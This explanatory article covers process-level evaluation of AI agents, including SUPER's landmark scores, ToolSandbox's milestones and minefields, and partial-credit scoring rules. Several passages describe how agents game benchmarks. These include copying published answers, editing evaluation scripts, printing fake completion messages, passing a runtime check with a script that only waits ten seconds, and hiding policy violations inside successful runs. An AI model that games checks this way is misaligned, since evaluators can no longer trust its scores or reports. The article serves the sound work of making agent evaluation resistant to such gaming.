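# Process-level evaluation of AI agents: landmark checks, error localisation and resistance to benchmark gaming

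## How AI agents are tested and what a final score leaves out

An AI agent is a language model that acts in an environment over many steps by running commands, calling tools or clicking. Researchers and companies test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a method for scoring each attempt. Most benchmarks score only the final result, meaning the answer the agent submits or the state in which it leaves a database or code base. Process-level evaluation scores or checks what happened during the run, alone or together with the result. People use it to find out where agents fail, and in the hope that it will stop agents from earning high scores without doing the work.

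*SUPER* (2024) is a benchmark built on little-known research repositories. In a task modelled on those in the benchmark, an agent receives the code behind a research paper and has to install it, load a dataset, train a small model and report the model's score. The agent will probably run into a missing package, a version conflict or a dataset whose column names do not match those in the code.

A trajectory is the full record of one run, including the agent's actions, the environment's responses and any messages. Some papers call it a "transcript" or "trace". The grader is the program, model or person that turns a run into a score, and a language model used as a grader is called an LLM judge. For the task above, the grader can be a few lines of code that compare the reported number with the one from a reference solution, a correct solution that usually comes from an expert.

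Every agent benchmark tests a language model together with the software that enables it to act as an agent. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this software the harness and treats a score as belonging to the model and harness together. Results also vary from run to run, so evaluators repeat each task and report either pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, or pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. For an agent that succeeds in 75% of its runs, pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, about 98%, and pass^3 is 0.75³, about 42%.

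### Grading only the result

Outcome-based evaluation scores a run only by its final answer or final state. The scoring method depends on what the agent produces. *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2026) lists unit tests for code, a comparison of database states for customer-service tasks, and answer matching for questions with one short answer. The agent's own claim of success does not affect the score. A flight-booking agent may write that it has booked the flight, but Anthropic defines the outcome as whether a reservation exists in the database.

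There is a strong case for grading only an agent's final response. Yehudai and colleagues describe this kind of evaluation as fast, inexpensive and easy to automate. It also allows comparison between agents that work in quite different ways, since the grader needs only their final output. Agents can therefore choose their own method. One may install every package at the start, another may wait for error messages and fix them one at a time, and another may replace the repository's data loader with its own. All three pass if they report the right number. Anthropic recommends this approach from experience. Many teams want to check that an agent made certain tool calls in a certain order, but such tests are brittle because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not foresee.

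An outcome grader can still be wrong about the outcome. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set two conditions for a trustworthy score. Outcome validity means that a positive result indicates success at the task. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Of the ten popular benchmarks they assessed, seven had flaws in outcome validity and seven in task validity. An agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, because some tasks include requests that an agent should refuse and the grader counted empty responses as refusals.

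Graders also mark good work as wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing research results, in part because the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed the bugs and switched to a less constrained harness, the score was 95%.

Careful design can repair faults like these. Two limits remain even when the grader is right about the final result.

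### What a correct verdict still leaves out

All failed runs get the same final score. In the running task, an agent that cannot install the repository gets zero because it reports no number. An agent that installs it, loads the data, trains the model and then crashes while computing the score gets zero for the same reason. On hard tasks, where most runs fail, the final score therefore barely separates a nearly competent agent from a hopeless one, and developers cannot tell from it what to fix. One remedy is partial credit, which awards points for the parts of an unfinished task that the agent completed. This requires subgoals, which are parts of the task whose completion a grader can judge separately.

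An agent may also score zero because the task or the grader is faulty. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails a task in every one of many trials, the task is most likely broken. An evaluator can read the trajectory to tell whether the agent made a real mistake or the grader rejected a valid solution. OpenAI gives a similar reason for the trace-grading tools it offers developers, saying that "black-box" evaluations provide less data on why an agent succeeds or fails.

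The other limit is that a final score gives full credit for a right answer reached the wrong way. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. A model was asked how many face masks a man uses every two days if he changes his mask twice every time he goes out and goes out three times a day. It correctly worked out six masks a day, then wrote the nonsensical statement that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and reached the right answer, 12.

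An agent can reach the correct final result by cheating or breaking rules. In the running task, it could skip the training and copy a score from a table in the repository's documentation. A customer-service agent could skip an identity check and still leave the database in the correct state. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined runs of three models on τ-bench and judged that between 27% and 78% of the reported successes concealed violations, such as breaking the airline's policy or misinforming the customer. GPT-5 served as the judge and was also one of the three models tested, though the researchers analysed 131 cases by hand.

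*Willful Disobedience* (2026), which applies a different tool to the successor benchmark τ²-bench, reports at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 runs that had a perfect outcome score. That figure makes the runs look somewhat worse than they were, because a very common violation was sending the user a message and calling a tool in the same turn, which broke the protocol but often changed nothing in the database. The seriousness of a "corrupt" success depends on which rule the agent broke, and neither headline percentage separates serious violations from trivial ones.

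### Gaming by the agent and overfitting by the developer

An agent can take a wrong route by mistake or by exploiting the test. Reward hacking means getting a high score or reward by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the intended task. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a program rewards a model for its results during training and the model can learn an unintended trick that earns a high reward. Benchmark gaming means raising a benchmark score without the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, whether the agent or its developer does it. A gamed pass is a run marked successful even though the agent did not do the intended task.

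In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman divide cheating by agents into two categories. They work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, and took their examples from the center's own test logs. In solution contamination, the agent obtains information that improperly reveals the answer, such as an online walkthrough. In grader gaming, it exploits a gap in the automatic scoring, for instance by disabling checks that its code would fail. In the running task, copying the published score would be solution contamination, and editing the evaluation script to print a better number would be grader gaming.

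NIST counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, even if the task prompt did not prohibit it and regardless of what the model understood or should have understood. This is a sensible definition for measurement because an unintended solution distorts the score whether or not the agent meant to cheat. Unintended solutions also distort comparisons by putting agents that solve the task as intended at a disadvantage.

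Developers can inflate a score even if the agent doesn't cheat during the run. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) describes STeP, then the top agent on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of real websites. STeP scored 35.8%, more than ten percentage points above the next agent. Its developers had written policies for the specific tasks in the benchmark. For example, to reach a user's profile on the Reddit copy, the agent added a fixed ending to the web address, which would fail if the site changed its address format. This design was reasonable because the developers wanted STeP to handle tasks known in advance, but anyone who used the leaderboard to predict performance on unfamiliar websites would have been misled.

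The standard defence against benchmark gaming is a held-out test set, which contains tasks that developers cannot see while they build the agent. *AI Agents That Matter* found suitable held-out tasks in only one of eight benchmarks that covered a whole domain, such as web browsing. Developers now let a coding agent repeatedly rewrite the harness in response to benchmark scores, and *Bad Genius* (2026) points out that this can pick up shortcuts that work throughout the benchmark. Even good held-out tasks do not expose these shortcuts if they follow the same protocol. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the general problem adaptive overfitting, in which repeated evaluation and tuning leak information about the benchmark into development.

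The practical damage from this is less clear than the warnings suggest. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes what happened when researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that had been heavily reused for years. Accuracy fell on the new images, but improvements on the old test sets largely carried over. A meta-analysis of many competitions likewise found little evidence of substantial overfitting. However, image classifiers do not have hand-written policies for individual test items, so these results are more reassuring about routine tuning than about a case like STeP.

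The distinction matters for process checks because a trajectory records what the agent did but little about how its developer prepared it. In a trajectory, STeP going straight to the right page looks like competence. Some evaluators therefore guard against the two problems separately. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) sets agents to improve published machine-learning results. A separate evaluation agent computes every score on test data that the working agent cannot reach, and an auditing agent inspects each trajectory for gaming.

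### From marking mathematics to watching agents

The idea of grading steps developed in mathematical reasoning, where a language model writes out its working line by line. Uesato and colleagues ran what they describe as the first comprehensive comparison of grading steps and grading final answers on a natural-language task, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose working contains at least one wrong step, so it measures the mistakes that checking the answer misses.

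The method at the process-based end trained a model to imitate complete human-written solutions. The method at the outcome-based end let the model write its own solutions and trained it on those that reached the right answer. Final-answer error was nearly equal, at 22.3% and 23.5%. Trace error was 11.4% for the process-based model and 19.8% for the outcome-based one, with wide margins of error because the human raters often disagreed.

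They also trained reward models, which score a solution as it unfolds. An outcome-supervised reward model is trained to label every step by whether the final answer was correct. A process-supervised reward model learns from people who mark the first major mistake, with every earlier step counted as correct and that step and all later ones as incorrect. To the researchers' surprise, the outcome-supervised model agreed with the human step labels more often (85%) than with the answer labels it was trained on (77%). Their explanation is that recognising a sound step is easier than computing the answer internally. They warned against expecting the same result outside mathematics, because a wrong step in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer, while bad behaviour in other settings can earn a high rating.

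Their general rule was to use outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere. On reward hacking, they argued that an assistant rewarded for users' overall satisfaction has an incentive to steer users towards wishes that are easy to satisfy. If people instead judge each action on its own merits, an action earns no extra reward for changing users' wishes later, so the incentive disappears. This argument concerned a hypothetical agent, and the word problems could not test it.

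In 2023 Lightman and colleagues applied process supervision to harder problems, from the MATH dataset, and released PRM800K, which contains 800,000 human labels on individual steps. This time process supervision clearly beat outcome supervision on final answers too. Labels on that scale are expensive, and *LeanPRM* (2026) traces the search for substitutes. Math-Shepherd has a model complete the solution several times from a given step and labels the step by how often the model reaches the right answer. Such a label is a forecast of the outcome, so errors in checking the final answer also affect the step labels. LeanPRM itself takes its labels from Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof.

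Uesato and colleagues noted that the same distinction applies to any sequence of actions, but it is harder to apply to agents. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) observes that the correctness of an agent's action is not clear-cut, as it is for a line of algebra, and researchers have had to estimate it from what eventually happens. For example, running the training script before all packages are installed produces an error, but the error message may be the quickest way to learn which package is missing.

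Actions also change the environment. If the agent overwrites the dataset at step 5, every later step works on damaged data, even if that step looks sensible by itself. The steps can be done in many valid orders. For example, the agent may download the data before or after installing the code. Yehudai and colleagues call this the inherent limit of comparing a run with a single expected path.

### Three kinds of process check

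A process check for an agent tests whether a run reached certain points, whether each step was correct, or whether the agent followed the rules.

A landmark is an observable sign that an agent has completed a particular step towards the goal during a run, such as a line of output showing that training has finished. A landmark check searches the environment's output for a list of these signs, usually derived from a reference solution. Landmarks that must appear in a set order are called milestones. Landmark checks allow detours because they ignore what happens between landmarks.

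Step-by-step correctness labels, a method carried over from mathematics, can locate the point where an agent's run went wrong. They require the whole trajectory, divided into steps, and a person, LLM judge or formal checker able to evaluate each step in context. Judging steps in context is difficult, and Yehudai and colleagues criticise common tools for assessing each action in isolation and overlooking how steps depend on one another.

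Compliance checks need the text of the rules and the full transcript, including what the agent told the user. Cao and colleagues compare what the agent read with what it reported, what it claimed to have done with what it did, and its actions and statements with the written policy. A rule can also name a forbidden event, such as opening the file that holds the expected answer. Evaluators often attach a gate to such rules, so that one failed check makes an otherwise successful attempt count as a failure. With gates in place, no model in Cao and colleagues' study completed more than 24% of tasks cleanly in all four of its attempts.

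The same run can do well on one kind of check and badly on another. Suppose the agent installs the repository, loads the data, trains the model and gets a disappointing score, but reports the higher score from the paper. The output would contain every landmark up to the end of training. A judge of individual steps would find nothing wrong until the last message, which would break a rule that reported numbers must come from the agent's own run.

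## How landmark checks work in the SUPER benchmark

The word "landmark" already had a stricter meaning in automated planning, where a program receives a starting situation, a goal and a list of possible actions, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. *On the extraction, ordering, and usage of landmarks in planning* (Porteous, Sebastia and Hoffmann, 2001) defined landmarks as facts that must be true at some point in every valid plan. If a robot can enter a room only through a locked door, and only one key opens that door, then the robot must hold the key at some point in every valid plan, so "the robot holds the key" is a landmark. If the room also has an open window large enough to climb through, the same fact is no longer a landmark, even if most plans still use the key. Porteous and colleagues also worked out orderings between landmarks, hoping to speed up the search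 by letting a planner aim for the key first and the door second.

If a landmark in this strict sense never came true during a run, the run cannot have reached the goal. Proving that a fact is necessary requires a full description of the possible actions and their effects. Planning programs have such a description, but nobody has one for a neglected research repository, where even an expert can hardly predict the next error. *SUPER* instead takes its landmarks from what a single expert solution printed, and another successful run may never print them.

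### From an expert's notebook to a score

Researchers at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Washington built SUPER. Its little-known code repositories have a median of 14 stars on GitHub, compared with 12,557 for those in SWE-bench, a popular benchmark of software repairs. The team wrote 45 tasks by hand. In each, the agent must run one experiment, where possible on a dataset or model that the repository's documentation does not cover. To keep the cost of testing down, the tasks need at most ten minutes of computing and no graphics processor, so the instructions often limit the agent to ten examples or one pass through the training data.

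*SUPER* gives the example of a user who wants to train a model on their own data with a memory-saving method. The agent rewrites the code that loads the data, but the training script stops with an import error because one installed library is too new. The agent installs an older version, runs the script again and reports an accuracy of 0.27.

Freelance experts solved the tasks in Jupyter notebooks, which show code in cells with each cell's output underneath. They earned $30 to $40 an hour. The team paid $6,580 for 50 solutions and kept 45. The average solution has 14.4 cells and 44.3 lines of code. The experts noted every choice the task had left open, such as how many examples to process at once, and the team added these choices to the instructions. Otherwise, two agents could do the task properly and report different numbers. The team ran each notebook several times to confirm that the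 results stayed within 0.01 of each other.

An agent gets two scores on each notebook, one for accuracy and one for landmarks. Accuracy is the share of values in the agent's final answer that match the expert's to within 0.01. For the landmark score, the researchers picked out two to six pieces of the notebook's output, three on average, each as evidence that a step had succeeded. For example, "Loading data... 100%" is evidence that the data loaded, and "\*\*\* training completed \*\*\*" that training finished. After a run, a program searches the output of every cell the agent executed for these patterns. The landmark score is the percentage it finds.

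The landmark score is coarse. A task with three landmarks can only score 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Every landmark counts equally, whether the step behind it took one command or twenty. The order in which landmarks appear doesn't affect the score, although some other benchmarks use ordered milestones.

The search covers the environment's output, so an agent gains nothing by claiming in a message that it has trained the model. However, the agent's own code produces much of that output, and a command that prints "training completed" could match the pattern. An agent can also trigger a match by accident when it displays the training script's source code, which may include the line that prints the completion message. A loosely written pattern would count this as a completed training run.

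### Four runs of one task

Suppose a task has four landmarks: installing the packages, loading the data, completing the training and printing an evaluation score. The expert's answer is 0.27. Four invented runs show how the two scores can agree or disagree.

| Run | What the agent did | Landmark score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Followed the instructions and reported 0.27 | 100% | 100% |
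| B | Trained for three rounds instead of one and reported 0.34 | 100% | 0% |
| C | Installed the packages, then crashed while loading the data | 25% | 0% |
| D | Reported 0.27, with no landmark in the output | 0% | 100% |

Accuracy does not distinguish run B from run C. The landmark score does, but it does not distinguish run B from run A, because training with the wrong setting prints the same messages as training with the right one. The SUPER paper points out this weakness. A landmark is evidence that an action took place, but a wrong setting can still spoil the action's result.

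Accuracy and landmark score match in only one of the four runs, even though their means are close, at 50% and 56%. An evaluator has to compare the two scores run by run to know what happened.

One possible explanation for Run D is that the agent copied the answer. Copying the score from the original paper would usually fail in SUPER, because the tasks change the dataset or shorten the training. But Ai2 has released the expert notebooks with the benchmark, and agents need internet access to download code and packages, so an agent could find the solution online.

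The agent may also have guessed the answer, which is easier because SUPER keeps its experiments small to limit running costs. If an accuracy is computed from only ten examples, it must be a multiple of 0.1, so an agent that guesses 0.5 has a fair chance of being right.

A correct answer with missing landmarks may also mean that the agent did the task in another valid way. It could write its own training code that prints nothing, send the script's output to a file, or use a library version that words its messages differently. The SUPER paper describes a correct solution with missing landmarks as unlikely by design, but possible. A strict planning landmark would rule this explanation out. With SUPER's landmarks, a correct answer that triggers none of them is a reason to read the trajectory before accusing the agent of cheating.

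In the published results, an agent that used the open model Mixtral 8x22B scored 1.1% for accuracy but 0.0% for landmarks on the 45 tasks. That accuracy equals half of one task, so the agent may have got one of two values right in a single answer. This looks more like a lucky guess than an unusual but valid method, although the scores alone are not enough to confirm it.

### Sub-problems and the 2024 results

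If an agent cannot install the packages in a full task, the benchmark cannot test whether it could have configured the training. The researchers therefore made 152 smaller problems from the 45 expert solutions. They did this by removing the cells that deal with one difficulty, such as adapting GPU code to run on a CPU, which they call masking. The benchmark runs the remaining cells that do not depend on the missing part, and the agent has to supply that part and reach a stated goal, such as running the training script successfully. The goals come from the original notebooks, so the same two scores apply.

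The researchers tested models from 2024 in different harnesses. SWE-Agent, designed for repairing software, has tools for reading and editing files. ReAct-SUPER is a simpler loop in which the model writes a thought, takes an action and reads the result. It also has an added command for editing files. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Harness and model | Accuracy, whole tasks | Landmarks, whole tasks | Accuracy, sub-problems | Landmarks, sub-problems |
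|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent, GPT-4o | 16.3 | 36.8 | 46.1 | 74.9 |
| ReAct-SUPER, GPT-4o | 14.4 | 42.6 | 41.6 | 72.5 |
| ReAct-SUPER, GPT-4o mini | 5.6 | 20.6 | 31.5 | 58.3 |
| ReAct-SUPER, Llama 3.1 70B | 6.1 | 9.6 | 22.8 | 38.3 |

The agent that was most accurate on whole tasks got 16.3% of the values right and reached 36.8% of the landmarks. The researchers took the gap as a sign that agents could help to set up repositories even when they could not finish the job. That is a reasonable interpretation, but the gap combines runs like B, which finished with a wrong number, and runs like C, which stopped early. It also includes runs that hit a limit on time or text before the agent submitted an answer, which scored zero for accuracy but still got credit for the landmarks they had reached.

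Results for the two weaker models suggest that landmarks can give a developer information that accuracy does not. GPT-4o mini and Llama were practically tied for accuracy on whole tasks, since the difference between 5.6% and 6.1% is about a quarter of one task, but GPT-4o mini reached more than twice as many landmarks. It was also clearly more accurate on the sub-problems, where both models succeeded often enough for a meaningful comparison, so the gap in landmarks reflected a real difference between the models.

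The evidence from the stronger agents is less favourable. With GPT-4o, ReAct-SUPER reached more landmarks than SWE-Agent on whole tasks, but SWE-Agent was slightly more accurate on those tasks and also more accurate on the sub-problems. A developer who chose by landmarks would have picked the less accurate agent. The landmark score seems most useful when nearly all agents have accuracy close to zero. Once agents begin to finish tasks, accuracy becomes more informative and the weakness in run B matters more.

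Landmarks also added little when the team tested its editing command, because the landmark score and accuracy would have led to the same decision. On the sub-problems, adding the command to a plain ReAct loop raised the landmark score from 65.7% to 72.5% and accuracy from 37.0% to 41.6%.

### Which steps failed

An average landmark score does not show which landmarks the agents missed. *SUPER* breaks down failures using its sub-problems, which the researchers sorted by type of difficulty. Accuracy was lowest on preparing data (27%), configuring the experiment (38%) and reaching the final goal (43%), which can mean running the evaluation script and collecting the results. It was higher on resolving package conflicts (54%), fixing other errors in the code (61%) and getting the code to run without a graphics processor (73%).

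According to the researchers, agents did better when a specific error message showed them what to fix. Preparing a new dataset often produces no such message, so the agent has to read the repository to learn how its parts fit together. The agents commonly skipped this reading. Some added an option such as "n_examples=10" to a command without checking that the option existed. Once they had chosen an approach, they did not reconsider it until it failed.

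This account fits the numbers, but solution length may explain part of the pattern. The three hardest categories also had the longest expert solutions, in the same order. These averaged 22.7 lines of code for data problems, 8.2 for configuration and 6.5 for the final goal, compared with between four and six lines in the three easier categories. The study did not separate the two explanations.

### Tasks without an expert solution

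Expert solutions are slow and costly to collect, and 45 tasks are too few for training agents, so the team used GPT-4o to write another set from the documentation of other repositories. Automatic filters reduced 5,915 repositories to 1,006, from which the team obtained 604 tasks. In a sample of 100 tasks, 81 were feasible. Most of the other 19 had dead or restricted links to data, missing code, or instructions that made no sense for the chosen model.

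These tasks have no expert notebook, so there is no correct answer to compare with and no output to choose landmarks from. They use a check called Script-Executed instead, which the agent passes if the script named in the task runs for at least ten seconds without raising an error. The minimum time prevents the agent from passing with a script that quits immediately without an error, for instance after printing a message about a missing setting.

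The researchers tested Script-Executed on ReAct-SUPER's runs on the sub-problems, for which they already had the other scores. They counted a run as a success on the landmark score if it reached more than half of its landmarks. Script-Executed agreed with the landmark score in 90% of cases, but with accuracy in only 69%. A rule that called every run a failure would have agreed with accuracy in roughly 58% of cases, since this agent's accuracy was 41.6%.

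Both checks are based on signs that the code ran, and neither compares the result with the right answer, so the high agreement with landmarks is weaker support than it appears. The 31% disagreement with accuracy is about as large as the gap between ReAct-SUPER's landmark score and its accuracy on the same problems. This would be expected if most disagreements were scripts that ran properly but produced a wrong number.

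The SUPER paper gives two reasons why Script-Executed and the landmarks sometimes disagreed. Some scripts produced the correct answer and then crashed on a last, unimportant step such as drawing a figure. Others ran for more than ten seconds but failed much later because of a bad setting. The paper warns that an agent that knows about the Script-Executed check could manipulate it, for example by replacing the training script with one that waits ten seconds and stops. It recommends the check for developing agents and uses the expert tasks for the benchmark itself.

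### Scores since 2024

The models in the original study are now long out of date. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) includes the 45 expert tasks in a larger suite of tests for research agents, under the name SUPER-Expert. Using a plain ReAct loop, GPT-4o scored 5.9%, o3 16.3%, Claude Sonnet 4 22.6%, GPT-5-mini 34.6% and GPT-5 41.1%. These figures are imprecise because there are only 45 tasks, and the margin of error for GPT-5 is about 13 percentage points either way. They also aren't directly comparable with the 2024 results, in which GPT-4o scored 12.2% with a similar loop. Within *AstaBench*, though, the rise from GPT-4o to GPT-5 is far too large to be due to chance.

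Newer models have improved further. Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026) reports April tests of models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The top scores for writing and running code rose substantially, and GPT-5.5 scored highest. That category combines SUPER-Expert with CORE-Bench and one other benchmark, so the size of the gain on SUPER itself is unclear. On CORE-Bench's hardest tasks, a late-2025 model scored 78%, compared with a top score of 21% the year before, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). CORE-Bench's maintainers declared it solved. The same survey notes that almost all the test results it collects come from models older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. SUPER's 2024 accuracy figures are therefore not a reliable guide to what agents can do today.

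Future scores on SUPER may also be harder to interpret, because General Reasoning, a company that builds training environments for AI, now offers SUPER-Expert as one of them. A model trained on these tasks could do well on them without being equally good at running unfamiliar research code.

*AstaBench* gives no landmark scores for SUPER-Expert. One of its agents, Asta Code, still contains the software for checking landmarks, but the official score depends only on whether the final answer matches the expert's. This makes some results hard to interpret. GPT-5 scored 41.1% in the plain ReAct loop but only 3.6% in Smolagents Coder, a harness where the model acts by writing Python code. Bragg and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have tuned GPT-5 for ReAct-style work. The Smolagents runs also cost about 8 cents per task, compared with 59 cents for ReAct, so the agent may have been giving up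 early. Landmark scores could help to test this, because runs that ended during installation would reach few landmarks, while runs that finished the experiment with the wrong settings would reach nearly all of them.

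## Ordered milestones, forbidden events and partial credit

SUPER counts landmarks in any order and weights them equally. This can mislead when one step is useless unless another came before it, or when a single mistake makes the rest of the run worthless. Other benchmarks order their checks, add a bonus for finishing, or set the score to zero after a forbidden event, so the same run can score 80% under one rule and zero under another.

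### Sending a text message in ToolSandbox

*TOOLSANDBOX* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) is Apple's benchmark for agents that use the tools of a simulated phone. It has 1,032 test scenarios and 34 tools for jobs such as searching contacts, setting reminders and checking the weather. A language model plays the user. Many tools work only if the phone has the right settings, and the agent often learns this from an error message.

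In one scenario, the user asks the agent to send a text message while the phone's cellular service is off. The scenario has four milestones:

1. The cellular setting changes to "on".
2. The agent calls the contact-search tool with the correct arguments.
3. The agent calls the messaging tool with the correct arguments, after milestones 1 and 2.
4. The message database contains a message with exactly the right phone number and roughly the right text, after milestone 3.

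The milestones form a directed acyclic graph, a set of points joined by arrows that never loop back. Each arrow means "must come before". Arrows run from milestones 1 and 2 to milestone 3, and from milestone 3 to milestone 4. No arrow joins milestones 1 and 2, so the agent can do them in either order.

ToolSandbox saves a copy of the phone's databases and a record of the tool calls at every turn of the conversation. After the run, a program compares each milestone with each turn and gives the pair a similarity between 0 and 1. It then looks for the assignment of milestones to turns that has the highest average similarity without breaking the order in the graph. That average is the milestone score:

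milestone score = (sim₁ + sim₂ + … + simₘ) ÷ m

Here m is the number of milestones and sim is the similarity between a milestone and the turn assigned to it.

In Lu and colleagues' example run, the agent finds the contact, tries to send the message and gets an error. It then turns on the cellular service and tries again. The two attempts to send the message look the same, but only the second can count as milestone 3, because it comes after milestone 1. The failed attempt doesn't lower the agent's score, because the benchmark tracks efficiency separately by counting turns.

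If the agent had turned on the service after the error and then stopped, it would have reached milestones 1 and 2 and scored 0.5. A checker that ignored order would also have credited the failed attempt and given a score of 0.75.

The similarity measure depends on the type of data. A setting has to match exactly, while the text of a message gets a score for the words it shares, in the same order, with the expected text. When a milestone covers several items, the program takes the geometric mean of their similarities. If the phone number is right (1) and the text scores 0.81, milestone 4 scores √(1 × 0.81) = 0.9. With the other three milestones at 1, the whole run scores 0.975. If the number is wrong, its similarity is 0, so milestone 4 scores 0 however good the text is.

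An agent that messaged the wrong person would therefore fail milestones 3 and 4 but still score 0.5 for the first two. The agent that never sent the message would get the same score, although most users would much prefer no message to one that reached a stranger.

A milestone can also refer to an earlier one. For instance, the designers can require that a database stayed unchanged between two milestones, or that a value in one tool call came from the output of a previous call. The second condition can catch an agent that guessed a correct value.

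Two of the larger models of the time scored lower than two smaller ones on the scenarios with dependent settings. GPT-4 scored 69.2 and Claude 3 Opus 74.5, while GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 82.6 and Claude 3 Sonnet 84.5. Lu and colleagues found that the larger models tended to issue several tool calls at once, even when one call depended on another. ToolSandbox is designed so that this always causes an error, for example when an agent turns on cellular service and sends a message at the same time.

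### When a forbidden event cancels the score

ToolSandbox calls its forbidden events minefields and uses them mainly in impossible tasks, where the designers have removed a tool the agent needs. In one such task, the agent needs the current time but has no tool that provides it. Any call to the tool that calculates the difference between two times is forbidden, because it would have to use an invented value. GPT-4 made up the current time, called the tool and scored zero.

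The program matches minefields to the run in the same way as milestones, then combines the two results:

final score = milestone score × 1 if the minefield score is 0
final score = milestone score × 0 if the minefield score is above 0

Any similarity to a minefield above zero cancels the run's score. If a designer defines a minefield with a loose text comparison, a good run could lose its score over a harmless resemblance.

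Penalising forbidden events also favours agents that do very little. Mistral 7B, a small open model, scored highest on the impossible tasks, at 76.8, compared with 42.0 for GPT-4o. On tasks that required several tool calls, Mistral scored 9.5 and GPT-4o 80.1. Mistral often wrote code when it should have called a tool, so it rarely called a forbidden one. Lu and colleagues describe its high score as a side effect of poor performance. Empty responses passed many of τ-bench's airline tasks for a similar reason.

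The side effect changed the overall ranking. Mistral finished ahead of Command R+, 29.8 to 24.7, although Command R+ did better on both single-tool and multi-tool tasks. Evaluators can avoid this by reporting scores on impossible tasks separately from scores on tasks that require work.

### Progress rates and bonuses for finishing

Many benchmarks use a simpler measure, the share of subgoals completed. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, call it the progress rate and apply it to household tasks, games, websites and software tools. For a task with K subgoals, the progress rate after step t is:

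rₜ = the maximum, over all steps i up to t, of (1/K) × Σₖ f(sᵢ, gₖ)

The state of the environment after step i is sᵢ, and f is 1 if sᵢ matches the sign of subgoal gₖ and 0 otherwise. For tasks such as filling in a spreadsheet, f instead measures how similar sᵢ is to the goal, on a scale from 0 to 1.

One household task is to put a clean egg in the microwave. Its subgoals are to open the fridge, take out the egg, wash it in the sink and put it in the microwave. An agent that has only opened the fridge has a progress rate of 25%. The formula takes the highest value reached so far, so an agent that completes three subgoals and then undoes its work stays at 75%.

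Ma and colleagues rewrote about 5% of their problems so that each goal had only one possible sequence of subgoals, which makes the subgoals more like landmarks in the strict planning sense. Agents can still take detours between subgoals.

To test the measure, four of the researchers rated the progress of 60 runs in each of eight task types without seeing the automatic score. The correlation between their ratings and the progress rate was above 0.95 for every type. This is good evidence that the formula captures what its designers mean by progress. Because the raters were the designers, it is weaker evidence that a user would see the same value in an unfinished task.

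The progress rate gives no special credit for finishing. Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, add a bonus for it. Their benchmark has 175 tasks in a simulated software company, each divided into "checkpoints" that earn more or fewer points depending on their importance. In one software task, the agent has to download a program's code, build the program and start it as a server. The score for a task is:

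score = 0.5 × (points earned ÷ total points) + 0.5 × S

S is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. On a task with four equal checkpoints, an agent scores 12.5% for passing one, 25% for two, 37.5% for three and 100% for all four. The fourth checkpoint it passes therefore adds five times as much to the score as each of the first three.

The best model that Xu and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and had an average score of 39.3%. Applying the formula to these figures shows that the model earned about 48% of the available points overall and about 26% on the tasks it did not finish.

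In *WebArena-Pro* (2026), which tests agents on websites, when a check fails, every check that depends on it fails too. The partial score is the share of checks passed, but only a perfect score counts as a success. By contrast, *AgencyBench* (2026), a set of long tasks for autonomous agents, counts a task as passed at 60% of its full score.

### One run, five rules

Suppose an agent has to install a repository, load the user's dataset, train a model, compute its score and report the result. Each step has one equally weighted check. The agent installs the repository but trains the model on a sample dataset that came with the code. It then computes and reports that model's score. It fails only the check for loading the user's data.

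| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, as in AgentBoard | 4 ÷ 5 | 80% |
| Completion-weighted, as in TheAgentCompany | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 | 40% |
| Prerequisites, as in WebArena-Pro | 1 ÷ 5 | 20% |
| Gated, as in ToolSandbox, if training on other data is a forbidden event | 0.8 × 0 | 0% |
| Pass mark of 60%, as in AgencyBench | 80% is above 60% | Pass |

The prerequisite rule gives 20% because training, computing the score and reporting the score all depend on having the right data. If the agent had failed only to report the result, the additive and prerequisite rules would both have given 80%.

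The reported number is useless to the user, so zero is the fairest score for them. A developer who wants to know what the agent can do would learn more from the 80%, since the agent clearly can install code and train a model. Readers can learn little from a benchmark's scores unless they know which scoring rule it uses.

### The best of several attempts

Evaluators who repeat each task need a way to combine the progress made in the separate attempts. Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, propose MaxProgressRate@k. For each task, they take the attempt with the most progress out of k attempts, and then average over all tasks:

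MaxProgressRate@k = average over tasks of max(progress₁, …, progressₖ)

If an agent reaches 25%, 75% and 50% of the subgoals in three attempts at a task, the task contributes 75%. It would contribute nothing to pass@3, because no attempt succeeded.

Chong and colleagues at SAP and Stanford University rewrote milestones from 37 ToolSandbox scenarios as short notes such as "Agent should enable Wifi". An LLM judge reads the transcript and decides whether the agent fulfilled each note. The researchers dropped ToolSandbox's graph and its minefields, so their scores do not reflect forbidden events.

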